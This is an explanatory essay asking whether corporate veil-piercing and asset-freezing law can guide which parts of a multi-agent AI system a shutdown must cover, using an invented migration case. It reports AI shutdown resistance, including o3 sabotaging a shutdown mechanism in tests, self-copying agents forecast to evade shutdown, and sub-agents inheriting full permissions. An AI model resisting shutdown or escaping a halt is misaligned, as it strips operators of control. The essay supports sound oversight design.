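# Limits of the corporate-group analogy for real-time AI shutdown

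## Why compare an AI system with a group of companies?

The corporate-group analogy compares an AI system made of many cooperating programs to a group of companies under one owner. In both, the parts are formally separate but may act as one, and an outsider eventually has to decide which of them belong together. Courts decide this for companies, typically because someone wants money from a company other than the one that owes it. For an AI system, the decision falls to whoever wants to switch it off.

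Language models now often divide long jobs among several running copies. One copy, with its own task, memory and permissions (an *agent instance*), starts others (its *sub-agents*) and hands them work. Together with their tools and background programs, they form a *composite AI system*, and no obvious line separates it from everything else on the same computers. Company lawyers have argued since the nineteenth century over a similar question about where to draw the boundaries of a group of companies, so it is reasonable to ask how much of their answer still applies when the aim is to halt a running AI system.

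### One owner, several legal persons

Company law starts from *separate legal personality*, the principle that each company has its own rights, property and debts, distinct from those of its owners. The classic authority is the House of Lords' *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd*. Aron Salomon had made boots for over thirty years when he turned his business into a company in 1892. The law required seven shareholders, so his wife, a daughter and four sons held one share each, and Salomon held 20,001. The company paid him partly in debentures, secured loan notes whose holder is repaid before ordinary creditors. The company failed after strikes and a slump in the boot trade. After an outside lender took what he was owed, about £1,055 remained. Salomon claimed it as a secured creditor, which left nothing for the unsecured creditors, who were owed £7,733.

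The trial judge treated the company as Salomon's alias and held him liable for its debts. The Court of Appeal agreed that he should pay, calling the arrangement a scheme contrary to the Companies Act. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed both decisions on 16 November 1896, though the case is usually dated 1897, when the law reports printed it. Lord Halsbury thought the founders' motives were irrelevant once the company legally existed. Lord Macnaghten considered the company "at law a different person altogether", even if the same people ran the business and received the profits.

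A *corporate group* is several such companies under common ownership or control. Usually a parent company holds the shares of its subsidiaries, which may hold shares in other companies. The rule in *Salomon* applies at every level. A parent is not liable for a subsidiary's debts merely because it owns all of the subsidiary, and sister companies are not liable for one another's debts.

*Veil piercing* is an exception in which a court disregards a company's legal separateness and holds its owner or a related company answerable. In the textbook example, an employee who has promised not to compete with a former employer sets up a company to do the competing. Formally, only the company competes, but a court may well see it as a cover. English courts rarely pierce the veil, and the tests vary from country to country.

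### When has "it" stopped?

Now an invented case on the AI side. An analyst asks an agent on her laptop to move her firm's customer records from an old database to a new one. This lead agent starts five sub-agents:

- Two copiers move the records. They work inside the lead agent's own conversation, each in a separate process.
- An archivist moves scanned documents, in a background session on the same laptop.
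- A checker compares record counts that the lead agent sends it. It uses another developer's cheaper model and runs on a rented server.
- An indexer makes the new database searchable. It runs in the firm's cloud account, and the finance department has since given it invoices to process as well, under finance's own permission.

All the agents except the checker run on the same model and hold an access key to the customer records. The lead agent also leaves a copy of the key with the cloud provider's scheduler, along with a short script to delete the old database at two in the morning. At six in the evening, the analyst notices that the copiers are garbling names. She wants to stop the job and has to work out what that requires shutting down.

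AI systems made up of many agents are not unusual. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, describes sub-agents, teams of sessions that message each other, and a command that splits one change among 5 to 30 sub-agents. Background sessions keep running after the user closes the window, and the screen that lists them has no separate rows for the sub-agents a session has started, according to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* explains that scheduled jobs run in the company's cloud even when the user's laptop is shut.

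The analyst could draw the system's *boundary*, which determines what counts as part of it, in at least six places.

| Boundary | What stops | What carries on | Who else suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One process | Lead agent | All five sub-agents, the script | Nobody |
| One conversation | Lead agent, copiers | Archivist, checker, indexer, the script | Nobody |
| All copies of the model | Lead agent, copiers, archivist, indexer | Checker, the script | Finance, and every other user of that model |
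| Everything sharing the goal | All of them, if a script can have a goal | Nothing, if she reads the goals correctly | Finance, and anyone else helping with the move |
| Everything holding the key | Lead agent, copiers, archivist, indexer, the script | Checker | Finance |
| Everything on the same computer | Lead agent, copiers, archivist | Checker, indexer, the script | Whatever else runs on her laptop |

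Philosophers who ask what people are talking to when they talk to an AI start from a similar list. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) distinguishes the abstract model, one execution of it, a conversation, and the larger software scaffold around it.

The script is the part that can do irreversible damage, but four of the six boundaries exclude it. It is also the only part that contains no AI, which is a problem for definitions based on intelligence. *The subagent problem is really hard*, an early essay on AI control, notes that once an AI has created sub-agents, "turning off the original AI is of little value". The best definition of a sub-agent it offers is a reactive intelligence with planning abilities, but it immediately rejects this because an AI could build its sub-agents to fall outside whatever definition people had chosen. The deletion script falls outside this definition even though nobody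 designed it to.

Grouping AI instances by shared goal looks best in the table only because the goals are treated as known there. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) favour using goals to tell AIs apart for legal purposes, but they concede that goals are hard to identify. Observers have to infer an AI's goals from its behaviour, and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

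The usual signs that something has stopped are also weaker evidence than they seem. Zhu and Wang (2026) examine each of them in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. An acknowledged cancellation shows that some service accepted the request or tried to act on it, but the underlying work may still finish. When a process exits, that shows only that one process has ended. Revoking a key disables that key, but perhaps not a second key derived from it or an operation that a provider has already accepted.

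Their own proposal draws the boundary by authority. The operator retires the original grant of permission, puts a barrier at every service that could still act on it, and accounts for whatever is in transit between services. In the example, the migration would stop, and the indexer could keep processing invoices if finance's permission alone was enough. In a small test suite with no real providers, an already scheduled action still went through in two runs that used only cancellation and in one that retired the grant without a barrier at the receiving end. It was blocked in two runs that both retired the grant and added the barrier. This is probably the most precise answer available to the analyst's question, but the method covers only services registered beforehand, and the result is "indeterminate" if one of them exposes no information about its pending work.

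### What company law seems to offer

Few operators have prepared in that way, and company law seems useful here. Judges who pierce the corporate veil look past the paperwork to ask who really controlled the subsidiary, whether the companies mixed their money, and whether the separate company was only a front. The parts of a composite AI system roughly correspond to those of a corporate group, and the system seems to need the same kind of inquiry because its formal divisions (processes, sessions, accounts) are such a poor guide to which parts act together.

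| Company group | Composite AI system | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Parent company | Orchestrating agent, which hands out the work | A parent owns its subsidiary's shares; the agent owns nothing |
| Subsidiary | Sub-agent | A subsidiary has directors and accounts of its own |
| Shared money and staff | Shared credentials, memory and computing power | Spending money uses it up; using a credential does not |
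| Sham company, set up to dodge an obligation | Disposable process, started for one act and then gone | A dissolved company leaves a public record |

Arbel and colleagues point out two further attractions of the comparison. A company remains the same company after every manager, employee and shareholder has changed, and a similar rule would be useful for an AI system whose parts come and go. The law can also hold a company responsible when nobody can say which employee did the wrong. Their article opens with a scenario set in 2030, in which a home-internet assistant creates seventeen copies of itself and brings in other firms' models. The FBI then inquires about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and none admits to having authorised the access. If the whole system were answerable, nobody would need to identify the agent responsible.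 Their summary of the argument on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), notes that "Corporate law has faced this kind of question before."

The shared-resources row should be treated with more caution than it usually is, because an AI agent can pass on its permissions and still keep them. A parent company that moves a million pounds into a subsidiary no longer has that million, and the transfer leaves a trail. *AuthorityLens* (2026) examined several coding agents and found that in OpenAI's Codex, eligible sub-agents inherit the main agent's permissions in full, so each new one independently holds the same authority. In OpenCode, another coding agent, a helper meant only to explore a codebase could bring about, on its own, all 537 outcomes open to the main agent. Some helpers are more limited: in Google's Gemini tool, one could only read files, and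 another could bring about none of the outcomes tested. But where permissions are copied in full, stopping the main agent takes no power away from the others.

### Who pays, and what to halt

A boundary can be used to decide who pays for harm or what to halt. To *halt* a system is to stop its activity now, whether or not anyone later restarts or deletes it. Courts developed veil piercing to decide who pays.

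A boundary for liability can leave some people out and still work. The creditors in Salomon v Salomon needed only one person with money, so it made no difference to them whether the boundary included Salomon's daughter, who held a single share. If a court draws the boundary too widely, an appeal can correct most of the error because money can be returned.

A shutdown boundary has to include every part of the system, since a single omitted part may finish the harmful act or restart the others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an agent copies itself, secures its own computing power and evades shutdown, and instances that an organisation believes it has retired survive as a "shadow population". This is a forecast, but the analyst's forgotten script poses the same problem on a small scale. Drawing the boundary too widely also does harm, and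 the harm is immediate. For example, the finance department loses a night's invoices, or every customer of a popular model loses service.

Deterring AI agents and halting them can also call for different units. Arbel and colleagues want to deter them directly, and explain their choice of unit with the example of twins. If Betty misbehaves and Anna always takes the blame, Betty has no reason to stop. If the twins are content as long as either prospers, the law has to punish both. The boundary should therefore follow shared goals when the purpose is deterrence. Goals matter much less for a halt, because the deletion script has none and will run anyway.

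They may still affect how much models resist being halted. The article cites 2025 tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Telling models that the machine held their only copy increased resistance among those that already resisted. Arbel and colleagues take this as a hint that some models extend a kind of self-concern to their copies. A change in a prompt's wording is weak evidence for that, but if they are right, halting every copy could be harder than halting one for reasons unrelated to the number of machines.

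No published work seems to use veil piercing or group law to decide which processes a halt should cover. Related work is mainly about responsibility and sanctions. The familiar legal model for AI agents is the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf; *AI agent agency* lists five works from 2019 to 2025 that use it. Srinivasan (2026) objects that such scholarship assumes a single principal directing a single agent. Brensing (2026), in *Legal Personhood as Functional Instrument*, proposes that AI systems operate through a two-tier company structure. Arbel and colleagues compare the multiplying of AI agents to people hiding behind subsidiaries of subsidiaries, and propose an "algorithmic corporation", a registered company that humans own and AIs run.

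Blycha, Myint and colleagues come closest to this analogy in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). They call an agent, together with all the agents acting under authority derived from it, a "collection", and compare it with a parent company and its subsidiary to show a difference. A company must register its subsidiary, which then has its own legal identity and directors, whereas an agent can create further agents with no record of the authority each one acts under.

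That difference is one of three that weaken the analogy when the aim is to halt the system. A company is on a register and acts through people whom a court can name and punish. The archivist and the copiers are on no register, and the analyst may not know they exist, although the firms whose computers they run on are fairly easy to find. The second difference is timing. Courts decide who belongs to a group after the event, using documents and witnesses, while the analyst has until two in the morning. The law does have quicker tools, such as orders that freeze assets before anyone has settled who owns them. The third difference is how fast the group can change. Adding a subsidiary takes signatures and a filing, while the lead agent can start five more sub-agents as the analyst reads her list of the first five.

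## How does a court decide that several companies are one, and how long does it take?

American and English courts both presume that each company in a group is legally separate. Anyone who wants to hold a parent or sister company responsible has to show why the court should set that presumption aside. American judges look broadly at how the companies behaved, while English judges ask whether someone used a company to evade a duty they already owed.

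### The American test

The details of the test vary by state. According to Open Casebook's *Limited Liability* (2024), a chapter of an American law textbook, most versions require domination and injustice.

Domination means that an owner controlled the company so completely that it was independent in form only. Lawyers also call this "unity of interest", or call the company the owner's "alter ego". Judges check whether the company kept proper records, whether its own directors made its decisions, and whether the owner used its money as their own. Some also check whether it started with enough money for the risks of its business, because an owner who starts a company with almost nothing may have intended it to go bankrupt if sued. Many groups pool their cash in a single bank account, but this is usually harmless if the books record how much belongs to each company.

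Injustice has to mean more than an unpaid debt, since limited liability exists to protect owners from their company's debts. Fraud is probably the most common ground for finding injustice, but evading a statute also counts. Texas once allowed shops to sell certain goods on Saturday or on Sunday, but not on both. One businessman formed a second company that supposedly ran his store on Sundays, with the same staff and stock but different signs. In *Clark's Texas v. Stewart* (1971), the court held that this evasion was enough.

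Judges can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In 1982 a drunk driver hit Kenny and Peggy Baatz, who later sued both the bar that had allegedly served him and the family that owned it. The bar's company had bought the business for $155,000, with $5,000 down, and two of the owners had personally guaranteed the rest. In *Baatz v. Arrow Bar* (1990), the majority of South Dakota's Supreme Court counted the guarantee in the family's favour because the owners were backing the company's debt, whereas a sham company typically pays its owners' debts. The dissenting judge thought the guarantee proved that the owners were the real buyers.

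*United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) limits what a claimant can achieve by proving control. CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, had owned a chemical company whose Michigan plant polluted the soil and groundwater, and the federal government wanted CPC to help pay for the cleanup. A unanimous Supreme Court held that a parent may own all of a subsidiary, share directors with it and supervise its budget without becoming liable for the subsidiary's actions. Courts presume that a director of both companies acts for the subsidiary when doing the subsidiary's business. The parent is liable if a court can pierce the corporate veil or, whatever the corporate structure, if the parent ran the polluting plant itself.

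This distinction between running a company and running a plant may be the most useful part of the doctrine for someone trying to stop an AI system. The analyst in the earlier example needs to know which components, including the deletion script, can still change the old database. She doesn't really need to know whether the indexer belongs to the lead agent.

### The narrower English rule

People harmed by asbestos at a Texas factory won a judgment there against Cape, the English parent of a mining and marketing group. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), they asked the English courts to enforce it, arguing that the group was a single economic unit and that Cape had therefore been present in the United States through its subsidiary. The Court of Appeal refused, holding that a parent may arrange its group so that liability for *future* activities falls on another member, and that this alone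 does not justify disregarding the subsidiary.

*Prest v Petrodel* (2013) began as a divorce. Yasmin Prest wanted properties that belonged on paper to companies her husband controlled, including a £4 million London house. Lord Sumption, who gave the first judgment in the Supreme Court, separated two situations that lawyers had tended to run together:

- **Concealment:** a company hides who is really acting or who really owns something. The court finds out the facts and has no need to disregard the company.
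- **Evasion:** a person who already has a legal duty deliberately puts a company he controls in the way of it. Here the court may pierce the veil, but only to remove the advantage he gained.

There was no evidence that Michael Prest had set up the companies to escape his obligations in the divorce, so the court could not pierce the veil. However, he had contributed to the price of the properties, and the judges concluded that the companies held them on trust for him, so the court could order the companies to transfer them. Lady Hale doubted that every case fits neatly under one of Lord Sumption's headings, and Lord Walker thought veil piercing was only a label for a mixture of other rules.

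The evasion rule would not help the analyst much. The lead agent left its script with the scheduler before she told anything to stop, so there was no duty to evade at the time. Looking for concealment is more useful, because she only has to find out what is acting through what and doesn't have to prove bad faith.

### How often courts pierce the veil

Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, collected the decisions on the subject in the Westlaw legal database up to 1985 and coded 85 reasons that judges might give. Courts pierced the veil in 40.18% of 1,583 cases. They never did so for a company with publicly traded shares, although the sample included only nine such companies.

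Within corporate groups, claimants reached a parent through its subsidiary in 37% of cases and a sister company in 42%. The rate was 43% when the owners were individuals, and nearly 50% when there was only one such owner. Oh (2010), in *Veil-Piercing*, also found that individual owners were at greater risk than corporate groups. *The Modern Law of Corporate Groups* (Matheson, 2009) is an empirical study of parents and subsidiaries, and Matheson published a general one in 2010. The overall rates for Oh and for Matheson's later study come from *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor*, a survey of the research by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

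| Study | Material | Main result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | 1,583 US decisions up to 1985 | Courts pierced in 40.18% | Settled and unreported cases |
| Oh | 2,908 decisions, 1658–2006 | Courts pierced in 48.51% | Settled cases |
| Matheson's 2010 study | US decisions, 1990 to April 2008 | Courts pierced in 31.86% | Settled and unreported cases |
| Boyd and Hoffman | Federal complaints, 2000–2005 | Small firms lost more motions | State courts; disputes settled before filing |
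| Gevurtz | Over 300 successful claims from almost four years | About three-quarters had a rational basis | Failed claims |

The studies disagree about whether contract or tort claims succeed more often. Thompson found that courts pierced the corporate veil in 42% of contract cases but only 31% of tort cases, which typically concern accidents and other harms outside any contract. This surprised many scholars, because a supplier can refuse to deal with a financially weak company, while an accident victim has no such choice. Contract cases more often involved misrepresentation, but the gap remained after Thompson excluded cases that did. Oh treated fraud as a separate category and found that tort claims succeeded more often than contract claims, and that fraud claims succeeded most often.

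Classifying cases as contract or tort may be part of the problem. In *Disputing Limited Liability*, Boyd and Hoffman (2010) found that most complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, combine several kinds of claim. They consider such labels inaccurate, at least at that stage.

Boyd and Hoffman also criticize the practice of counting only reported decisions. In an earlier survey of federal trial courts, only 178 of 5,736 judicial actions, about 3%, came with a written opinion. Judges choose when to write one, and may do so partly to avoid reversal on appeal. Boyd and Hoffman therefore followed disputes through the court files, including motions that never led to a published opinion. Companies with few employees were more likely to lose, roughly in line with Thompson's figures for companies with few owners. Unexpectedly, conservative judges were more receptive to veil-piercing claims than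 liberal judges were.

Settlement also distorts the evidence from reported cases. *Judicial Compliance in District Courts* explains that when the law becomes more favorable to claimants, defendants have more reason to settle, so judges see a different mix of cases than before. Thompson acknowledged that reported cases might be unrepresentative but thought the bias was modest, partly because success rates had barely changed over several decades. This is weak evidence, because settlement could keep the rate steady even while the law changed. In *If the Veil Doesn’t Fit*, Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen later examined thirty years of decisions to see whether the Great Recession had affected them, and again found more continuity than change.

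Critics have called the doctrine freakish and unprincipled. Gevurtz (2025), in *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?*, tested this by asking whether judges who pierced the veil could rationally have found that the owners deceived creditors or improperly took money out of the company. In about three-quarters of the decisions, they could have. This is decent evidence that judges are not acting at random when they pierce the veil, but the test is generous and doesn't cover the claims that judges rejected.

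These percentages cover only disputes that people thought worth taking to court, and in most of the studies only those that a judge decided. They therefore don't give the probability that a court will treat a particular group as one company.

### Twelve years over one chemical plant

The government sued CPC in 1989. After a fifteen-day trial in 1991, the district court held CPC liable. A panel of the appeal court reversed part of that decision. The full appeal court then set aside the panel's ruling and decided in 1997, by seven votes to six, that CPC was not liable. In 1998 the Supreme Court sent the case back for a closer look at G. R. D. Williams, CPC's environmental affairs director, who held no post at the subsidiary.

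In 2001, the district court decided that Williams had not run the plant. According to *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003), the court found that he had asked for copies of correspondence and advised the subsidiary to delay spending on pollution control, which it did not do. He never visited the plant and attended only one meeting with state regulators. The court regarded his involvement as normal oversight by a parent company.

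In another case, Kayser-Roth was liable as a parent because one of its officers was central to the subsidiary's environmental decisions and had chosen to use the chemical that caused the contamination. Cannon and Michaels reviewed several such rulings and found that no single factor decided them. Most of the courts examined each activity separately and gave little guidance on when many small interventions might together amount to control.

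CPC had sold the subsidiary in 1972, 29 years before the 2001 ruling. The subsidiary was already defunct when the government sued.

Smaller disputes are quicker but still take years. The Baatzes sued in 1984, and the ruling that protected the bar's owners came in 1990. The Prests divorced in 2008, and the Supreme Court decided their case in June 2013.

Such delays are hard on people like Peggy Baatz, who lost a leg in the crash. The legal system can tolerate the delays because the usual remedy is money. A claimant who wins years later can receive the sum with interest if the defendant still has the money, which a freezing order may help to preserve. Prest's London house also could not be moved while the case went on.

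Even the Michigan cleanup did not have to wait for a ruling on CPC. The pollution statute lets the government pay for a cleanup from a special fund and sue the responsible companies afterwards. The Environmental Protection Agency had taken on the site by 1981, eight years before the lawsuit.

The analyst has eight hours. If the script deletes the only copy of her firm's old records, a court may eventually award compensation, but it cannot restore the records.

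### One company for some purposes

A court that pierces the veil does not merge the companies. They keep their own accounts, directors and registrations, and any other creditor generally has to bring its own claim. Under Lord Sumption's evasion rule, the court may remove only the advantage that the owner gained by using the company.

Pargendler, in *The Fallacy of Complete Corporate Separateness*, distinguishes two kinds of separation:

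- **Asset partitioning** keeps a company's property and debts apart from its owners'. Veil piercing is an exception to this.
- **Regulatory partitioning** keeps other legal duties, penalties and characteristics apart, such as nationality or a promise not to compete. Pargendler calls exceptions to this "veil peeking".

Veil peeking is far more common and needs no fraud. During the First World War, the House of Lords treated a tyre company registered in Britain as German under the wartime trading ban, because Germans controlled it. The court still approved *Salomon* and accepted that the company was a separate person with its own liabilities. An English court later held that a film made by a British company was not British, because an American company owned 90% of the film-maker. In American competition law, a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other because they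 count as one actor. Some sanctions rules use ownership thresholds for a similar purpose.

Whether several companies count as one depends on why someone is asking. Pargendler criticises lawyers who argue that because a company is a distinct legal person, the law must insulate it from its owners in every respect. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI agents. An agent with its own process or account has a distinct identity in the computer's records, but this does not determine whether it should keep running when someone halts the agent that started it.

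The indexer shows why a boundary that depends on purpose would be useful. It belongs to the migration while it indexes customer records, but not while it processes finance's invoices. Ending its process stops both jobs, while Zhu and Wang's method of withdrawing permission stops only its migration work. That method would not stop an agent that could do harm without the permission it withdraws.

### Trying the test on the five sub-agents

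If a judge applied the American factors to the analyst's system and its operator had kept complete logs, some of the evidence would be available almost immediately.

| What a court weighs | Counterpart in the example | What logs could show in seconds | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Who starts and instructs whom | The lead agent started all five sub-agents and scheduled the script | Whether its direction went beyond ordinary supervision |
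| Mixed assets | The shared access key | All the agents except the checker hold it, and so does the scheduler | Whether sharing it blurred who had authority for what |
| Formalities | A separate task, permission and log for each agent | Which of these exist | Whether a missing one matters |
| Thin funding | Each agent's budget and time limit | The amounts | How much the job reasonably required |
| Evasion | An agent started to do what another may not | When it started and what restrictions then applied | Why the lead agent started it |
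| Injustice | Harm if part of the system keeps running | What it can delete and whose work it does | Whether protecting the records justifies stopping finance's work |

The evidence for domination is mostly quick to read, but domination alone is not enough to treat companies as one, because a parent normally controls its subsidiaries, just as a lead agent normally controls its sub-agents. Courts rely on injustice to pick out the few groups they should treat as one. Without that requirement, the test would place all five sub-agents and the script inside the boundary. This would have the advantage of including the script, which several of the analyst's other options missed. It would also include the indexer, but that would harm finance.

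An AI system could be easier to judge than a company in one respect. The indexer is in much the same position as a director who sits on the boards of both parent and subsidiary. A court has to presume which company the director was acting for, but a log might show which permission the indexer used for each action. The analyst can start with the log, though it is not conclusive, because an agent that holds both permissions could use finance's permission for the migration.

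Training software on past rulings would probably not remove the need for judgment. In a preliminary statistical analysis, Thompson found that the reasons most closely associated with piercing the corporate veil were the terms "alter ego" and "instrumentality". Judges use these words largely to announce a conclusion, so a program that learned to look for them would have little evidence to use before a judge had written anything.

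### Would a precise rule be easier to dodge?

Thompson gives a respectable defence of this vagueness, suggesting that more specific rules might invite greater abuse because investors and their lawyers would plan around them. State laws already limit the dividends a company can pay, for example, but courts still need veil piercing to deal with owners who leave a company with few assets. The Texan who used a different company on Sundays is an even better example, since he tried to follow the letter of a precise rule and the court ruled against him under a vaguer one.

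The argument may be stronger for AI because a capable agent could itself look for gaps in a published definition, a risk raised in the essay on the subagent problem.

But uncertainty deters people only if they expect to be around, with something to lose, when the court decides. A business owner may keep careful accounts because no lawyer can tell him exactly how careless he can be, but the deletion script will run regardless of that uncertainty. A vague standard also needs somebody to interpret it, and before two in the morning that is probably whoever has access to the off switch. That person may have good judgment, but nobody else can know in advance what they will stop.

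Some of the vagueness in company law also has a cause that doesn't apply to AI shutdown. As Open Casebook points out, veil piercing is supposed to prevent injustice in a system that deliberately lets owners leave their companies' debts unpaid. Courts have to protect limited liability while making exceptions to it, so the doctrine is bound to be untidy. Engineers give a copier its own process for reasons such as speed and security, not to protect the lead agent from the copier's debts. Someone halting the system can therefore stop processes across those divisions without undermining a principle like limited liability, and the concern is harm to bystanders, such as the finance department.

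Company law uses both precise and vague rules. It limits in advance the dividends that directors may pay, and courts can pierce the corporate veil when owners find a way around those limits. Rules for halting AI could also combine the two. The operator would immediately stop everything that the lead agent started or that holds its key, and a court could decide later whether someone had arranged the work to escape that rule. The threat of a later penalty might deter people from evading the rule, but it would not stop an agent that the rule had missed.

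## Can the law stop a company group before a court has decided who belongs to it?

The law can act against a company before a court settles which companies belong together, so company law does not act only after the event. Lawyers who need to stop a company quickly rarely start with veil piercing. An English judge can freeze a company's bank accounts without telling the company about the hearing. Regulators can take over a bank overnight, and a sanctions rule can cut off a subsidiary the day it is registered.

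### Freezing the money first

A *freezing order* forbids a defendant to move or spend assets before the court has decided the case. English courts have granted such orders since 1975. The law firm Stevens & Bolton explains in *The freezing injunction at 50* that applicants normally give no warning, because a defendant who hears of the application may empty its accounts. Applicants must show a good arguable case and a real risk that the assets will disappear, and the judge must also think an order just and convenient.

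At this stage the judge hears only the applicant. The Ministry of Justice's *Model Order for a Freezing Injunction* (2025), the template for English applicants, includes some protection for the respondent. Applicants must disclose facts that hurt their own case. They also promise to compensate the respondent, or anyone else, for losses the order causes if the court later decides they should. The respondent can answer at a second hearing, usually 7 or 14 days later. The court offices listed on the form close at 4:30 pm, but the High Court keeps a judge on call for emergencies at night.

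A freezing order normally covers assets only up to the value of the claim, plus interest and costs, and it lets the respondent pay living expenses, lawyers and ordinary business bills. It can therefore miss a hidden account and still protect a creditor who is owed £1 million, as long as another £1 million stays where it is, but someone halting an AI system has to stop every part of it.

Banks do most of the actual freezing, and they can be too slow. In January 2001, customs officials obtained orders against two companies, Brightstar and Doveblue, that owed large sums in VAT. The judge, Colman, in *Commissioners of Customs & Excise v Barclays Bank Plc*, set out what happened next, on facts that the court assumed to be true for a preliminary ruling:

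- **Brightstar:** Officials faxed the order to Barclays at 12.33 on a Monday. At about 14.30 the bank let £1.24 million leave the account, which it blamed on operator error.
- **Doveblue:** Officials faxed the order at 11.38 the next day. Doveblue could send payment instructions straight to the bank's payment centre through a system called Faxpay, without involving its branch. Barclays was still trying to block this route when £1.06 million left at about two o'clock. The banks that received the money refused to return it.

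Both orders identified the accounts, so Barclays knew what to stop but still failed to stop it within two hours. The House of Lords decided in 2006 that a bank in this position owes the applicant no duty of care, so Customs could not recover its loss from Barclays by proving carelessness. The law firm HSF Kramer (2006) notes that a bank can still be liable for contempt of court.

### Money in another company's name

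Defendants often keep assets in other companies, and courts can freeze them there. This power is called the *Chabra jurisdiction*, after *TSB Private Bank International v Chabra* (1992). Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Jurisdictional Limits of Enforcing an Arbitral Award* (2015) recounts that the judge in that case froze the assets of a company associated with the defendant, although nobody had made a claim against the company itself.

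The applicant needs good reason to suppose that the assets really belong to the defendant, according to Mondaq's *Case Alert*. Judges later extended the power to companies that owe the defendant money. In Woodland's version of the test, in the *Law Gazette*, the applicant must show that an eventual judgment could probably be enforced against those assets.

The provisional boundary doesn't simply follow share ownership. The model order's paragraph on the respondent's business is not meant for a separately incorporated company, even one the respondent owns. An applicant can ask for wider wording that covers anything a third party holds or controls on the respondent's "direct or indirect instructions", but has to justify it in each case.

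In 2015 the UK Supreme Court considered an order with that wording, which froze about £451 million of the assets of Mukhtar Ablyazov, the former chairman of a Kazakh bank. He had been drawing on loans and telling the lenders whom to pay. The court held that his right to do so counted as an asset under the wider wording, because he could direct where the money went. This is probably the closest test in this area of law to what the analyst needs, since it depends on who gives the instructions rather than whose name is on the account.

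The Chabra power is weaker against third parties abroad. In the case that the Kluwer blog describes, the creditor Cruz City wanted to freeze the assets of its debtor's foreign subsidiaries, but the judge found that he had no jurisdiction over them. Holmes, Mahdavi Jovainy and Bateman (2026), in *No jurisdiction, no Chabra relief*, report the same outcome for third parties in Spain, and say that even a strong case on the merits would not have helped. A court may therefore be unable to freeze money that a group keeps in subsidiaries abroad unless a foreign court agrees to act.

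The Privy Council, which hears appeals from several British territories, took a broad view of courts' power to freeze assets in *Broad Idea v Convoy Collateral* (2021). Convoy was suing a Dr Cho in Hong Kong and wanted to freeze the assets of a British Virgin Islands company. According to Wedlake Bell's *Broad Idea International Ltd v Convoy Collateral Ltd*, Cho owned 50.1% of the company, but it was not a party to the main claim. Convoy lost its appeal, but the majority said that a court can freeze one person's assets in support of an expected judgment against someone else, as Mondaq's *The BVI Common Law After Broad Idea* explains.

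All this is hard on third parties who have done nothing wrong. The article *Chabra Injunctions* describes them as suddenly pulled into a dispute between other people. The applicant promises to cover their losses and reasonable costs, which partly makes up for this if the applicant can pay.

American federal courts have less power. In *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), investors holding about $75 million of notes issued by a financially troubled Mexican toll-road builder persuaded a trial judge to stop it from transferring certain assets to other creditors. The Supreme Court reversed 5–4. Justice Scalia reasoned that federal judges have only the equitable powers that English courts had in 1789, and those courts did not freeze a debtor's property for an unsecured creditor who had not yet won a judgment. Justice Ginsburg dissented, arguing that debtors can now move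 money abroad almost instantly and that judges' powers should adapt.

After the ruling, claimants with a right to particular property can still ask a federal judge to freeze it, and state laws let some creditors seize assets before judgment. But if a creditor has only an ordinary claim for unpaid money, a federal judge in New York would have to refuse a freezing order that a London court might grant.

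### Taking over a bank overnight

A freezing order still needs a judge, while banking regulators can often act without one. *Resolution* is the official procedure for taking over a failing bank while keeping its essential services going.

Silicon Valley Bank announced on Wednesday 8 March 2023 that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of securities and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday and were waiting to withdraw about $100 billion more on Friday. California's banking regulator closed the bank on Friday morning and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Regulators prefer to close a bank after business on a Friday so that they have the weekend to work, but this bank was unlikely to last the day. By Monday a temporary bank under the FDIC's control was serving the failed bank's customers.

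The authorities dealt with the group one company at a time. The FDIC took over the bank but not its parent, SVB Financial Group, which filed for bankruptcy a week later. The Bank of England handled the separately incorporated British subsidiary and sold it to HSBC for £1 early on Monday. The parent later sued the FDIC for about $1.9 billion it had deposited at the bank. Such disputes take years, but regulators didn't have to resolve this one before they closed the bank.

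Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, ran out of cash in June 2017. On 6 June the European Central Bank concluded that it was failing or likely to fail. Before markets opened the next morning, the Single Resolution Board, the EU authority responsible for large failing banks, wrote the shareholders' stakes down to zero and sold the bank to Santander for €1. Santander bought the parent company, so it also acquired Popular's subsidiaries.

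The board acted on a hurried valuation that put Popular's worth anywhere between minus €8.2 billion and plus €1.3 billion. Shareholders and bondholders who had lost their money sued, and the EU's General Court rejected the leading challenges in June 2022, five years after the sale.

After the 2008 financial crisis, American and European lawmakers made large banks take part in *resolution planning*, which prepares in advance for a bank's failure. The resulting documents are often called living wills. An American plan must identify the group's most important companies and match them to its main businesses and critical services. It also describes how the companies depend on one another for things like funding, staff and computer systems, so that closing one does not unexpectedly disable the rest.

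Popular had a plan too, which the board had adopted in December 2016. Its preferred remedy was to make creditors absorb the losses while the bank stayed in business, but that would not have produced cash quickly enough, so the board chose a sale. Although the planned remedy was wrong, knowing which companies made up the group was probably still useful. Similarly, a list of AI agents and what each depends on could help an operator in an emergency that nobody had foreseen.

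### Half the shares

Sanctions law has an even faster way to settle which companies are covered. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury's sanctions agency, publishes a list of people and companies whose property Americans must freeze. Under its *50 percent rule*, Americans must also freeze the property of any company at least half owned by listed people or companies, even if no official knows about it. Since 2014, OFAC has added listed owners' stakes together when applying the rule. The rule applies without a prior hearing and covers a new subsidiary as soon as it exists.

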